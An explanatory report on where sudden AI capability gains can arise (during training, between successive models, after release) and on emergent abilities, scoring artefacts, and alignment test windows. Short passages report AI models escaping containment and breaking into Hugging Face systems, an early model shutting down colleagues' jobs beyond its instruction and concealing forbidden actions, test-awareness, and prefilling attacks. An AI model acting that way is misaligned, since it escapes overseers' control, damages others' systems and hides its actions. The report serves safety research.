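# Where sudden AI capability gains could occur: during training, between models and after release

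## How frontier models are trained, tested and released

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build each one in stages over many months. Its abilities can grow during training and again after release, when users connect it to new tools or use more computing power to generate its answers. The company's next model may be much more capable. A capability gain is an increase in what a model can do, measured on stated tasks with stated help and computing power. A gain is sudden if it is much larger than expected from the earlier trend over a stated interval, such as a number of training steps or the months between two releases.

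Sudden gains worry safety researchers largely because of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend and accept their oversight. Alignment methods are imperfect, and developers find the flaws by testing. How much testing a new ability gets before it can do damage depends on the stage of development or use at which it appears, who can run the model at that point, and what the model can access.

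### Training

A model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network predicts pieces of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore have to try a model out to discover what it can do.

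Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled tendency to help users or refuse their requests. At this stage, normally only the company's own researchers can run the model. It can affect almost nothing outside the training process, because a program scores its predictions and it has no tools or network connection.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. Researchers can test a checkpoint while training continues, or return to it if something goes wrong later. Anthropic tests several checkpoints, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model). It judges dangerous abilities from the candidates for release and from the trend across training. However, researchers find an ability in a checkpoint only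 if they test for it, and they can't detect a change between two tested checkpoints until they test the later one.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and, increasingly, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains in 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

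Researchers disagree about whether RL mostly draws out abilities that a base model already has or teaches it new ones. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an early 2025 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, takes the first view. It compares post-training to Formula 1 racing, where most teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain speed by improving aerodynamics and other systems. The two views are hard to tell apart in practice because pretraining datasets are so large that a model may already have encountered almost any skill in them.

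Alignment training is part of post-training, so a model halfway through that stage may already be a strong programmer while its alignment is unfinished. Developers reward the model for honesty, for refusing dangerous requests and for staying within its permissions, using the same techniques that make it a better programmer. Anthropic, for example, trains its models towards a written "constitution" of values. Developers also keep "helpful only" versions without safeguards, so that testers can measure raw ability without refusals interfering. Company staff and some outside evaluators run these versions.

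To learn programming through RL, a model also has to run commands and edit files, and it takes too many actions for humans to follow each one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists three barriers. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

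One reason for this caution, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. Another is that researchers sometimes run a model in far larger set-ups than a typical customer would. 日本時事新聞 mentions 10,000 agents (models that pursue a goal through many steps with tools) working together on one mathematical problem. Containment can also fail. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible.

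### Use inside the company and outside it

Before releasing a model to the public, the company that made it deploys it internally, which means employees use it for real work outside the research sandbox. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internally deployed model at OpenAI can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers the move to internal deployment a large change in risk because the model's actions can now directly affect the systems that build and run its other models. Containment then matters less, and the company relies more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that flag or block dangerous requests and actions.

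The length of this phase varies considerably. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about six months for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Outside testers are known to have had three weeks of access to the later GPT-5, and staff may have had it for longer. Some models are never released, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) includes these in its account of internal deployment. Outsiders usually learn little about who uses these models and for what. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and which uses the company prohibits, such as letting a model change its own weights.

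After public release, anyone with an account can run the model, including people who want to do harm with it, and the model can access whatever they connect to it, such as email, bank accounts or a hospital's files. The developer can still restrict and monitor this use as long as the weights stay on its own servers. If it releases an open-weight model, which anyone may download, the developer can't restrict or monitor its use, and can't recall it. Intermediate arrangements are also possible. In June 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of vetted partners.

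A model's capabilities can change after release, even if nobody retrains it. Users and other companies add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps. They can also increase its inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model on a task, so that it can reason for longer before answering or many copies can work on the same problem. Developers often fine-tune models after release, so the model offered under a product's name in December may differ from the one testers examined in June.

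### A round of alignment testing

To test an alignment method, a developer trains a model with it and then runs the model in situations like those it will face in use. Testers look for failures, such as lying about finished work or bypassing a security block. They try to find the cause, then change the training data or the scoring and train the model again. They then repeat the tests, including those the model passed before, because fixing one behaviour can make another worse.

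Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model of early 2026 with unusually strong hacking abilities, describes how the company tested the model before using it internally. Earlier models had gone into internal use as soon as a checkpoint looked ready. This time the company first kept the model from agentic work for 24 hours and let only a small group run it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. They replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders approved internal use.

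The worst behaviour appeared after the 24 hours of testing, when staff used the model under monitoring. For instance, when asked to stop one evaluation job, an early version shut down everyone else's similar jobs. Anthropic gives several reasons why testing missed this kind of behaviour. The problems arose in very long working sessions, which its automated tester had trouble simulating. A small test group could not reproduce the variety of a whole company's work, and the short deadline led people to focus on the most blatant failures. In response, the company changed the training at several points, and it judged the final version much improved, though not free of the problem.

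That history also shows why a round takes time. Anthropic counts many hundreds of hours of expert work and tens or hundreds of thousands of generated test transcripts for the full assessment. Rare failures also take many interactions to find. Early versions of Mythos Preview took a forbidden action and then tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If a failure occurs at a rate of exactly one in 100,000, independently each time, the chance of missing it in *n* interactions is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which drops to 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000. Those interactions also have to resemble real use, and each one is slow when an agent works for hours. More computers shorten the wait, but people still have to interpret the results, and retraining takes additional time.

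A model that passes a test under one set of conditions may behave differently when the tools, task length or kind of user change. It may also behave differently during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Using interpretability methods, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate was too low to change its overall assessment, which seems fair given its other evidence. The finding still makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

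A pass also holds only for the level of ability tested. If a model tries to get past a permission check and fails, it does no damage, and testers may see only a clumsy error. A stronger model with the same tendency would succeed. Something close to this happened with Mythos Preview. On tests that isolate a model's inclinations from its skills, every version Anthropic used looked safer than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The added risk came from the new model's greater abilities and from the harder jobs that people therefore gave it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also acknowledges that rigorous safety arguments are hard to make for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

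### Why the place of a gain matters

Developers tune their alignment methods on the models they have. These methods will probably need only small repairs if the next jump in ability is small, and testers can find out which repairs are needed. After a large jump, the methods may fail in ways that no weaker model could have revealed. A stronger version of this concern, the well-known "sharp left turn" argument, is that abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while alignment does not. Anthropic warns that its present methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems. It therefore matters whether the added ability appears in a sandbox with a few researchers watching, in a finished successor about to go to staff and customers, or in a product that millions of people already use.

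The test window is the time between a capability first existing and its first chance to do harm, in which developers can test and correct alignment. If a round of testing and retraining takes ten days, a thirty-day window allows about three rounds. The window opens when the capability first exists, even if nobody has noticed it, so discovering it late leaves less time to test and retrain. When the window closes depends on the harm. For damage to Anthropic's own systems, the window for Mythos Preview closed on 24 February 2026, when staff began to use the model after the 24-hour test. For harm through the outside partners the company announced on 7 April, it closed about six weeks later.

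A sudden gain can occur during training, between models or after release. A gain during training appears between checkpoints, which are saved copies of the same model. Suppose the copy researchers save on Monday gets long division wrong, and Thursday's copy gets it right nearly every time. Only the developer can run either copy, and if containment holds, neither can reach outside systems.

A gain between models is measured by comparing one finished model with the next. For example, a shop that uses a model to draft replies to customers might switch to the successor on the day it comes out and find that the new model can run the whole complaints desk. The ability developed during the successor's training, perhaps gradually, but the shop sees the whole change at once. How much warning the developer had depends on what it tested during training.

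A model can become more capable after release even if its weights don't change. For example, a model that plans holidays poorly from memory might book an entire trip once it has a web browser, a calendar and an hour to check its work. Testers try to anticipate such gains through elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test, but they have to guess which tools and how much computing power users will give it. If they guess too low, the public gets the new ability as soon as somebody finds the right combination.

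## What makes a capability gain sudden

The same capability gain can be sudden or gradual, depending on the measure of ability, the interval of training or time, and the earlier trend it is compared with. For example, a model that gets long division wrong on Monday and right on Thursday seems to have improved suddenly, but someone who tested it every hour in between might have seen its answers get closer to correct digit by digit.

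### Choosing a trend, an interval and a measure

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies have developed, measures suddenness in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* extends the earlier trend and calculates how many years early the new level arrived. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new version reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new version is 95 years early. If progress stalls for a century and then catches up with the trend all at once, the method counts no discontinuity, though people who lived through the catch-up would probably call it one.

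Whether a gain counts as sudden depends heavily on which curve the researcher extends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes the tonnage of the Royal Navy's first-rate warships between 1637 and 1876. Tonnage jumped ten years or more ahead of the trend eleven times if the trend is a straight line or an exponential, but never more than ten years ahead if it is a hyperbolic curve, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising.

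People who fit curves to AI progress have the same problem. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth, taken from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. But Epoch had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

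The interval between model sizes matters because developers tend to make each model several times larger than the last. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. A skill that is missing at 8 billion and present at 62 billion looks abrupt partly because nobody trained models of the sizes in between. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts this in theory but thinks it gives forecasters little help. Across the sizes that exist, performance on some tasks stays flat and then climbs, and extrapolating from the flat part would not have predicted the climb.

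Two measures of overall AI ability are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models' scores on the index have risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year. A graph of time horizons over the same period curves steeply upwards.

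Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that these are essentially the same picture with a stretched vertical axis. If a time horizon doubles at a steady pace, its logarithm rises in a straight line, but in hours each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined. Lewis points out that if the hours are taken literally, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything up to Opus 4.5. The two models came out about ten weeks apart and score 150 and 155 on Epoch's index.

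Lewis concludes that no measure of general ability has true units, meaning units that always represent the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for warmth. That seems right, and it makes claims about a "huge leap" in AI as a whole hard to assess. Claims about a specific task are easier to assess. For example, the share of attempts in which a model breaks into a particular network has a clear meaning, and so does a rise in that share.

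### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2022, several groups of researchers reported that language models acquired certain skills abruptly as they grew. Wei and his co-authors called these skills emergent abilities, meaning abilities that large models have, but small models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

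The best-known objection came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, who argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose that the chance *p* of getting a token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has *L* tokens, the scorer gives credit only when all of them are right, and errors are independent, then

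accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

whereas the average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the chance of a perfect answer rises more than fivefold. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that answers 0.1% of questions perfectly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it looks as if it can't do the task.

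Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple choice gives full marks if the model rates the right option as most probable and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general form of the multiple-choice case, in which a hidden score can grow slowly with the logarithm of a model's scale but a pass mark still turns that growth into a jump from 0 to 1.

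The formula is a considerable simplification, as its inventors acknowledged, because errors aren't independent. Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement that found only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text decisive. If that share held for a 100-token answer, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.95 would succeed about 63% of the time (0.95⁹), whereas the plain formula gives less than 1%. Still, tests have supported the general idea that small errors build up. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a formula based on accumulating error, with two adjustable numbers, matched accuracy well in almost all cases across eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts.

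*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) shows the same thing on more realistic problems. Of the 19 models tested, those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored near zero, while those trained with more scored far higher. A trend fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted how the stronger ones would do at every step of a problem except the last, which on one set of problems was only a simple division. The most likely explanation is that mistakes from the earlier steps had accumulated by then.

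### Tasks that allow no partial credit

The jumps still matter because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues note that a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong, but the correct answer is 9724.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares sudden capability gains to an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases smoothly, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once she can jump about that high. Reasoning tasks are more like a long row of hurdles, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The post adds that people often don't know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it. So a developer who can precisely predict a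 model's average error may still fail to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found several skills that stayed at chance level for much of training and then improved, even on measures that give partial credit. However, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) showed that a jump seen in single runs can hide a gradual change in the chance of success, measured over many repeated runs. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were artefacts, and did not deny that real ones could exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and the *International AI Safety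 Report 2026* says that researchers cannot yet tell whether new forecasting methods will make such abilities more predictable.

Both kinds of score are useful for safety. If an attack has ten steps and all of them must work, its success rate follows the last column of the table, so a modest improvement in the underlying skill can turn a slight danger into a serious one. Testers who know the ten steps can watch the middle column and detect the danger much earlier. But it is hard to know in advance what to watch. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, objected that the scoring argument doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

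### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

Many people saw OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, as an enormous leap over earlier models. When GPT-5 followed in August 2025, several newspapers and magazines took it as a sign that progress was slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* disputes that reading using METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. The estimates are nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

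Epoch AI puts the two steps at 36-fold and 25-fold, and finds both consistent with the longer trend. The first took 34 months, which is a doubling about every 6.6 months. The second took 29 months, a doubling about every 6.2 months, so the step that disappointed people was slightly faster. Epoch says that such comparisons involve subjective choices. METR's tasks also mostly test software work, so the figures can't show how the models compare at, say, writing or medical advice.

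People's impressions differed largely because of the interval between models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a time horizon of only 36 seconds, so its users saw a big change when GPT-4 arrived. By 2025, rival companies were releasing strong models so often that a model typically led Epoch's index for only about seven weeks, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. People therefore compared GPT-5 with models a few months old. On the index, GPT-4 has 126 points, OpenAI's o3-pro of June 2025 has 147.5 and GPT-5 has 150. Someone who switched from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gained 24 points in a day, compared with 2.5 for someone already using o3-pro.

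The choice of test also affected how large the gains looked. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 got 44% and GPT-4 got 86%, which left GPT-5 little room to improve. Harder tests show a much larger gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete reports that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

### Why a gap between models opens during training

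A simple calculation shows how early in its training a successor can overtake the model that customers are still using. Suppose that ability depends only on the compute *C* spent on training so far, and rises with its logarithm:

ability = *a* log *C* + *b*

The finished predecessor used an amount *C*₀. The successor's run will use *k* times as much, so after a fraction *f* of the run it has used *fkC*₀. It reaches the predecessor's level when *fk* = 1, that is, after 1/*k* of the run. The logarithm makes no difference to this result, which holds for any ability that rises with compute alone. It does determine how quickly the model moves ahead afterwards. The total gain over the predecessor is *a* log *k*, and the successor has made half of it when it has used √*k* times the predecessor's compute, or 1/√*k* of the run. For a run of 100 days at constant speed, this gives:

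| Compute compared with predecessor | Day it passes the predecessor | Day it has made half the gain | Share of run above the predecessor's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 25 | 50 | 75% |
| 10 times | 10 | 32 | 90% |
| 100 times | 1 | 10 | 99% |

The last column shows the part of the run in which the model is more capable than any on which the developer has tried its alignment methods. With a hundredfold increase, half of the gain arrives in the nine days after the first day. The developer can test checkpoints during this part of the run, but each one is already more capable than any model it has finished before.

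Gains between models thus accumulate during training runs. A model can improve steadily during a run and still be released with a large capability gap over the previous model. A sudden gain during the run will become part of that gap. This calculation excludes gains from tools or inference compute after release.

The figures are rough, partly because an unfinished checkpoint of a large model isn't equivalent to a finished smaller model. Developers shrink the adjustments to the weights over the course of a run, and a model performs best when this schedule ends with the run. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 separate small models, matching the schedule to the amount of text each one received. After 1/*k* of its run, the larger model's weights are still undergoing coarse adjustments, and it has been trained on less text than a finished smaller model with the same compute. It will probably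 pass its predecessor somewhat later than the table indicates.

A model's average error at predicting text is a better guide to its abilities than the compute used to train it. In one study's experiments, models of different sizes with the same error did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks. The researchers found one exception in published data on Meta's LLaMA models, where the largest, with 65 billion weights, did worse than smaller ones at the same error during the first tenth of its training. They suspected that smoothing in the published graphs caused the discrepancy.

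Post-training further complicates the comparison because the predecessor has been through it and a pretraining checkpoint has not. The checkpoint may recall more facts but be much worse at following instructions. Post-training also improves some skills far more than others. The recent speed-up that Epoch found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A successor might therefore overtake its predecessor in factual recall early in pretraining, but in programming only months later, during reinforcement learning.

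Sometimes the successor doesn't use more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 about 138. Under the formula, a new model with *k* below 1 would never catch up. Better training methods must have made the difference, and they have the same effect in the calculation as a larger *k*.

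### Steady growth past a threshold of harm

An ability can become dangerous without any sudden gain. Obsolete gives the example of open-weight models and biological weapons. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it judged that they might add marginally to the biological capabilities of existing open models. A developer could say the same of each later release until one could guide a person through every step needed to start a pandemic, even though every release was on trend.

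The threshold depends on the kind of harm. Lewis observes that an autopilot is useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded. Misuse varies in the same way. If an attacker can retry freely and the attempts are independent, a ten-step attack that works 11% of the time, as in the table of scores above, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the same model is much less dangerous.

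Steady growth lets developers estimate when models will reach a dangerous capability, provided they know roughly where the threshold lies. Suppose a type of attack becomes practical once a model scores seven points above today's best on Epoch's index. If scores rise steadily by 14 points a year, developers have about six months to prepare. If a single training run adds ten points instead, the model passes the threshold before the run ends.

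## Abrupt gains during pretraining

Developers track a pretraining run mainly through the loss, which is the model's average error at predicting the next token. The loss usually falls smoothly for weeks. A single skill can appear abruptly without interrupting this smooth decline, because the loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that one skill barely changes it.

### How a smooth curve can hide jumps

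Suppose a skill helps with one token in a million, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss then falls by 0.000003. A large model's average loss is typically around 2, and it varies by far more than 0.000003 from one batch of text to the next.

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the whole curve consists of such steps. In their "quantisation model", a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those that reduce the loss most. If the *k*th skill reduces the loss by 1/*k*², for example, the remaining reducible loss after *n* skills is about 1/*n*, which looks smooth on a graph. The tenth skill causes a visible drop because it removes about a tenth of what is left, while the thousandth removes only about a thousandth.

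The best-known jump in language models comes early in training, when induction heads form. Attention heads are the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use for the next prediction. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' use of long contexts improved sharply over the same period, while the loss showed only a small bump.

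Another well-known case is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then suddenly gets them right. Barez and colleagues caution that grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in many ways, including dataset size and how often the network sees each example. They also point out that most jumps are too small to show in the loss, so a steady loss curve is no evidence against abrupt changes.

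### Breaking the loss into parts

To find the jumps that averaging conceals, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, followed the loss on each token separately. They then split every change in it according to how the weights had moved. A model's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. For a short move,

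change in loss on a token ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction)

plus a small correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply and kept those along which it fell overall. They then grouped tokens whose losses fell along the same direction at the same time, on the assumption that these tokens depend on the same skill.

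They tried this on a model with 9 million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but missed the skill of carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% with the split-up loss. They also counted groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had flattened. None of the groups from the ordinary loss had one, compared with 35.5% of those from the split-up loss. The share was 3% when the directions were chosen at random, so the result depends on which directions are used to split the loss. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

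These breakthroughs are weaker evidence of sudden capability gains than the name suggests. A breakthrough is the step at which improvement accelerates most, even if that acceleration is small. When loss dropped sharply along one direction, the total loss on the same tokens often stayed fairly smooth, so someone testing the model's answers might have seen only gradual improvement. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and nobody has yet applied it to a large model.

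*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) looked for jumps in the text written by a model with only 3.6 million weights, which learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Hong and Hong plotted their results on a linear axis. Graphs of emergent abilities usually have a logarithmic axis for compute, which can make a long, steady improvement late in training look abrupt. In all five runs, the average length of correctly spelled words stayed near 1.5 characters and then rose to about 2.5, with no matching change in the loss.

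The change was abrupt mainly compared with the long flat stretch before it. The number of different correct words grew fastest between about steps 250 and 400 of a 600-step run, a quarter of the training. The experiment supports the claim that a reorganisation of what a model does may not show up in the loss, but a developer testing ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have seen this one happening.

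### Repeated runs with different random seeds

A random seed determines the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Frontier developers can rarely afford to repeat a run with another seed, so they don't know which skills the model acquired by luck.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the newer version of the repeated-runs study mentioned above. The team trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, failures and successes. The share of successes mostly rose gradually with model size. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error, so exact scoring alone doesn't explain them.

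The team also tested larger models. They took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. When a tenth of the new training data consisted of questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test, some copies scored near zero and the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When they repeated the procedure with a 1.5-billion-weight model, every copy scored around 25% or better. The copies near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the experiment mostly shows variation in a very simple skill, and in models that had already been through pretraining once.

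Even so, the result makes it harder for developers to forecast a large run from small pilot runs. If 10% of runs at the pilot size acquire a skill, the chance that five pilots all miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, even though full-size runs might acquire it almost every time.

Seeds affect both whether and when a skill appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, using five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights and ten seeds for each. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated string or working out which of two people in a sentence received something. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, about 0.7% of the run. The jump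 came at different points for different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the string, whereas all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested why the jumps were abrupt. They took the checkpoint just before a jump and forced up to 16 of its attention heads to use the attention patterns they would have after it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the model evidently lacked only the right pattern of attention. Such a pattern is hard to learn gradually because attending to roughly the right places may bring almost no benefit. In artificial tasks, models took longer to start improving when they had to search longer text. With the longest text, they made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the team nudged their attention towards the right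 places.

The main results come from single prompts. The timing of the jumps differed slightly between prompts, so they would probably look somewhat less sharp across a whole category of problems. Other experiments suggest that a model's behaviour can change abruptly without any one part of the model doing so. Barez and colleagues describe work in which many attention heads gradually became induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

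The same Pythia runs look much more regular when researchers average over many questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared all 50 runs and found similar accuracy across seeds, except for two outliers, both of which had sudden spikes in the loss. But on individual questions, models that differed only in seed agreed moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. So a developer can predict fairly well how many questions the next model will answer correctly without knowing which ones.

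### Checkpoints that switch back and forth

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, by Wen, Wu and colleagues, found that models can lose a skill after it has appeared. The studies so far mostly assumed that skills stay, and they used small models. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints of much larger ones from two open families, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), on prompts in which a shallow pattern competes with the real task. In one test, a model sees three correctly solved sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, and then has to work out 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the pattern answers 4.

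On this test, the larger Olmo model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Other tests set common misconceptions against the truth, or quick intuitive answers against careful reasoning, and produced similar switches. The switches also appeared in a continuous measure, the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. Ordinary training noise didn't cause them. A single extra training step made almost no difference to a checkpoint's behaviour, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

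At 2.19 trillion tokens, the model changed which of two available methods it used when the prompt suggested both. It could probably still subtract, since its accuracy on normal tests, including mathematical word problems, rose smoothly throughout. Wen and colleagues think that the methods compete for limited room in the network and that recent training data determines which one the model uses, though they haven't shown this directly.

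These switches matter for alignment because developers want good behaviour to rest on the right generalisation. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and this effect also strengthened and weakened between checkpoints. The researchers then gave two Olmo checkpoints the same general post-training, including a small amount of safety data. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens resisted prefilling attacks much better than the one from 4.9 trillion. In these attacks, an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The researchers had picked these two checkpoints for their contrasting scores, so the typical difference is probably smaller. Even so, developers can't assume that an alignment method tested on one checkpoint will work equally well on a slightly later one.

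### Whether small jumps add up to a dangerous one

None of the late jumps in these experiments was broad. Scores on ordinary tests changed smoothly while scores on Wen and colleagues' special tests swung, and the swings on different subjects were largely unrelated. For instance, whether a checkpoint ignored misleading patterns when classifying sentiment barely predicted whether it did so when classifying topics. Induction heads bring the broadest abrupt gain, since copying from context helps with almost any text, but they form so early that the model can do little else at that point.

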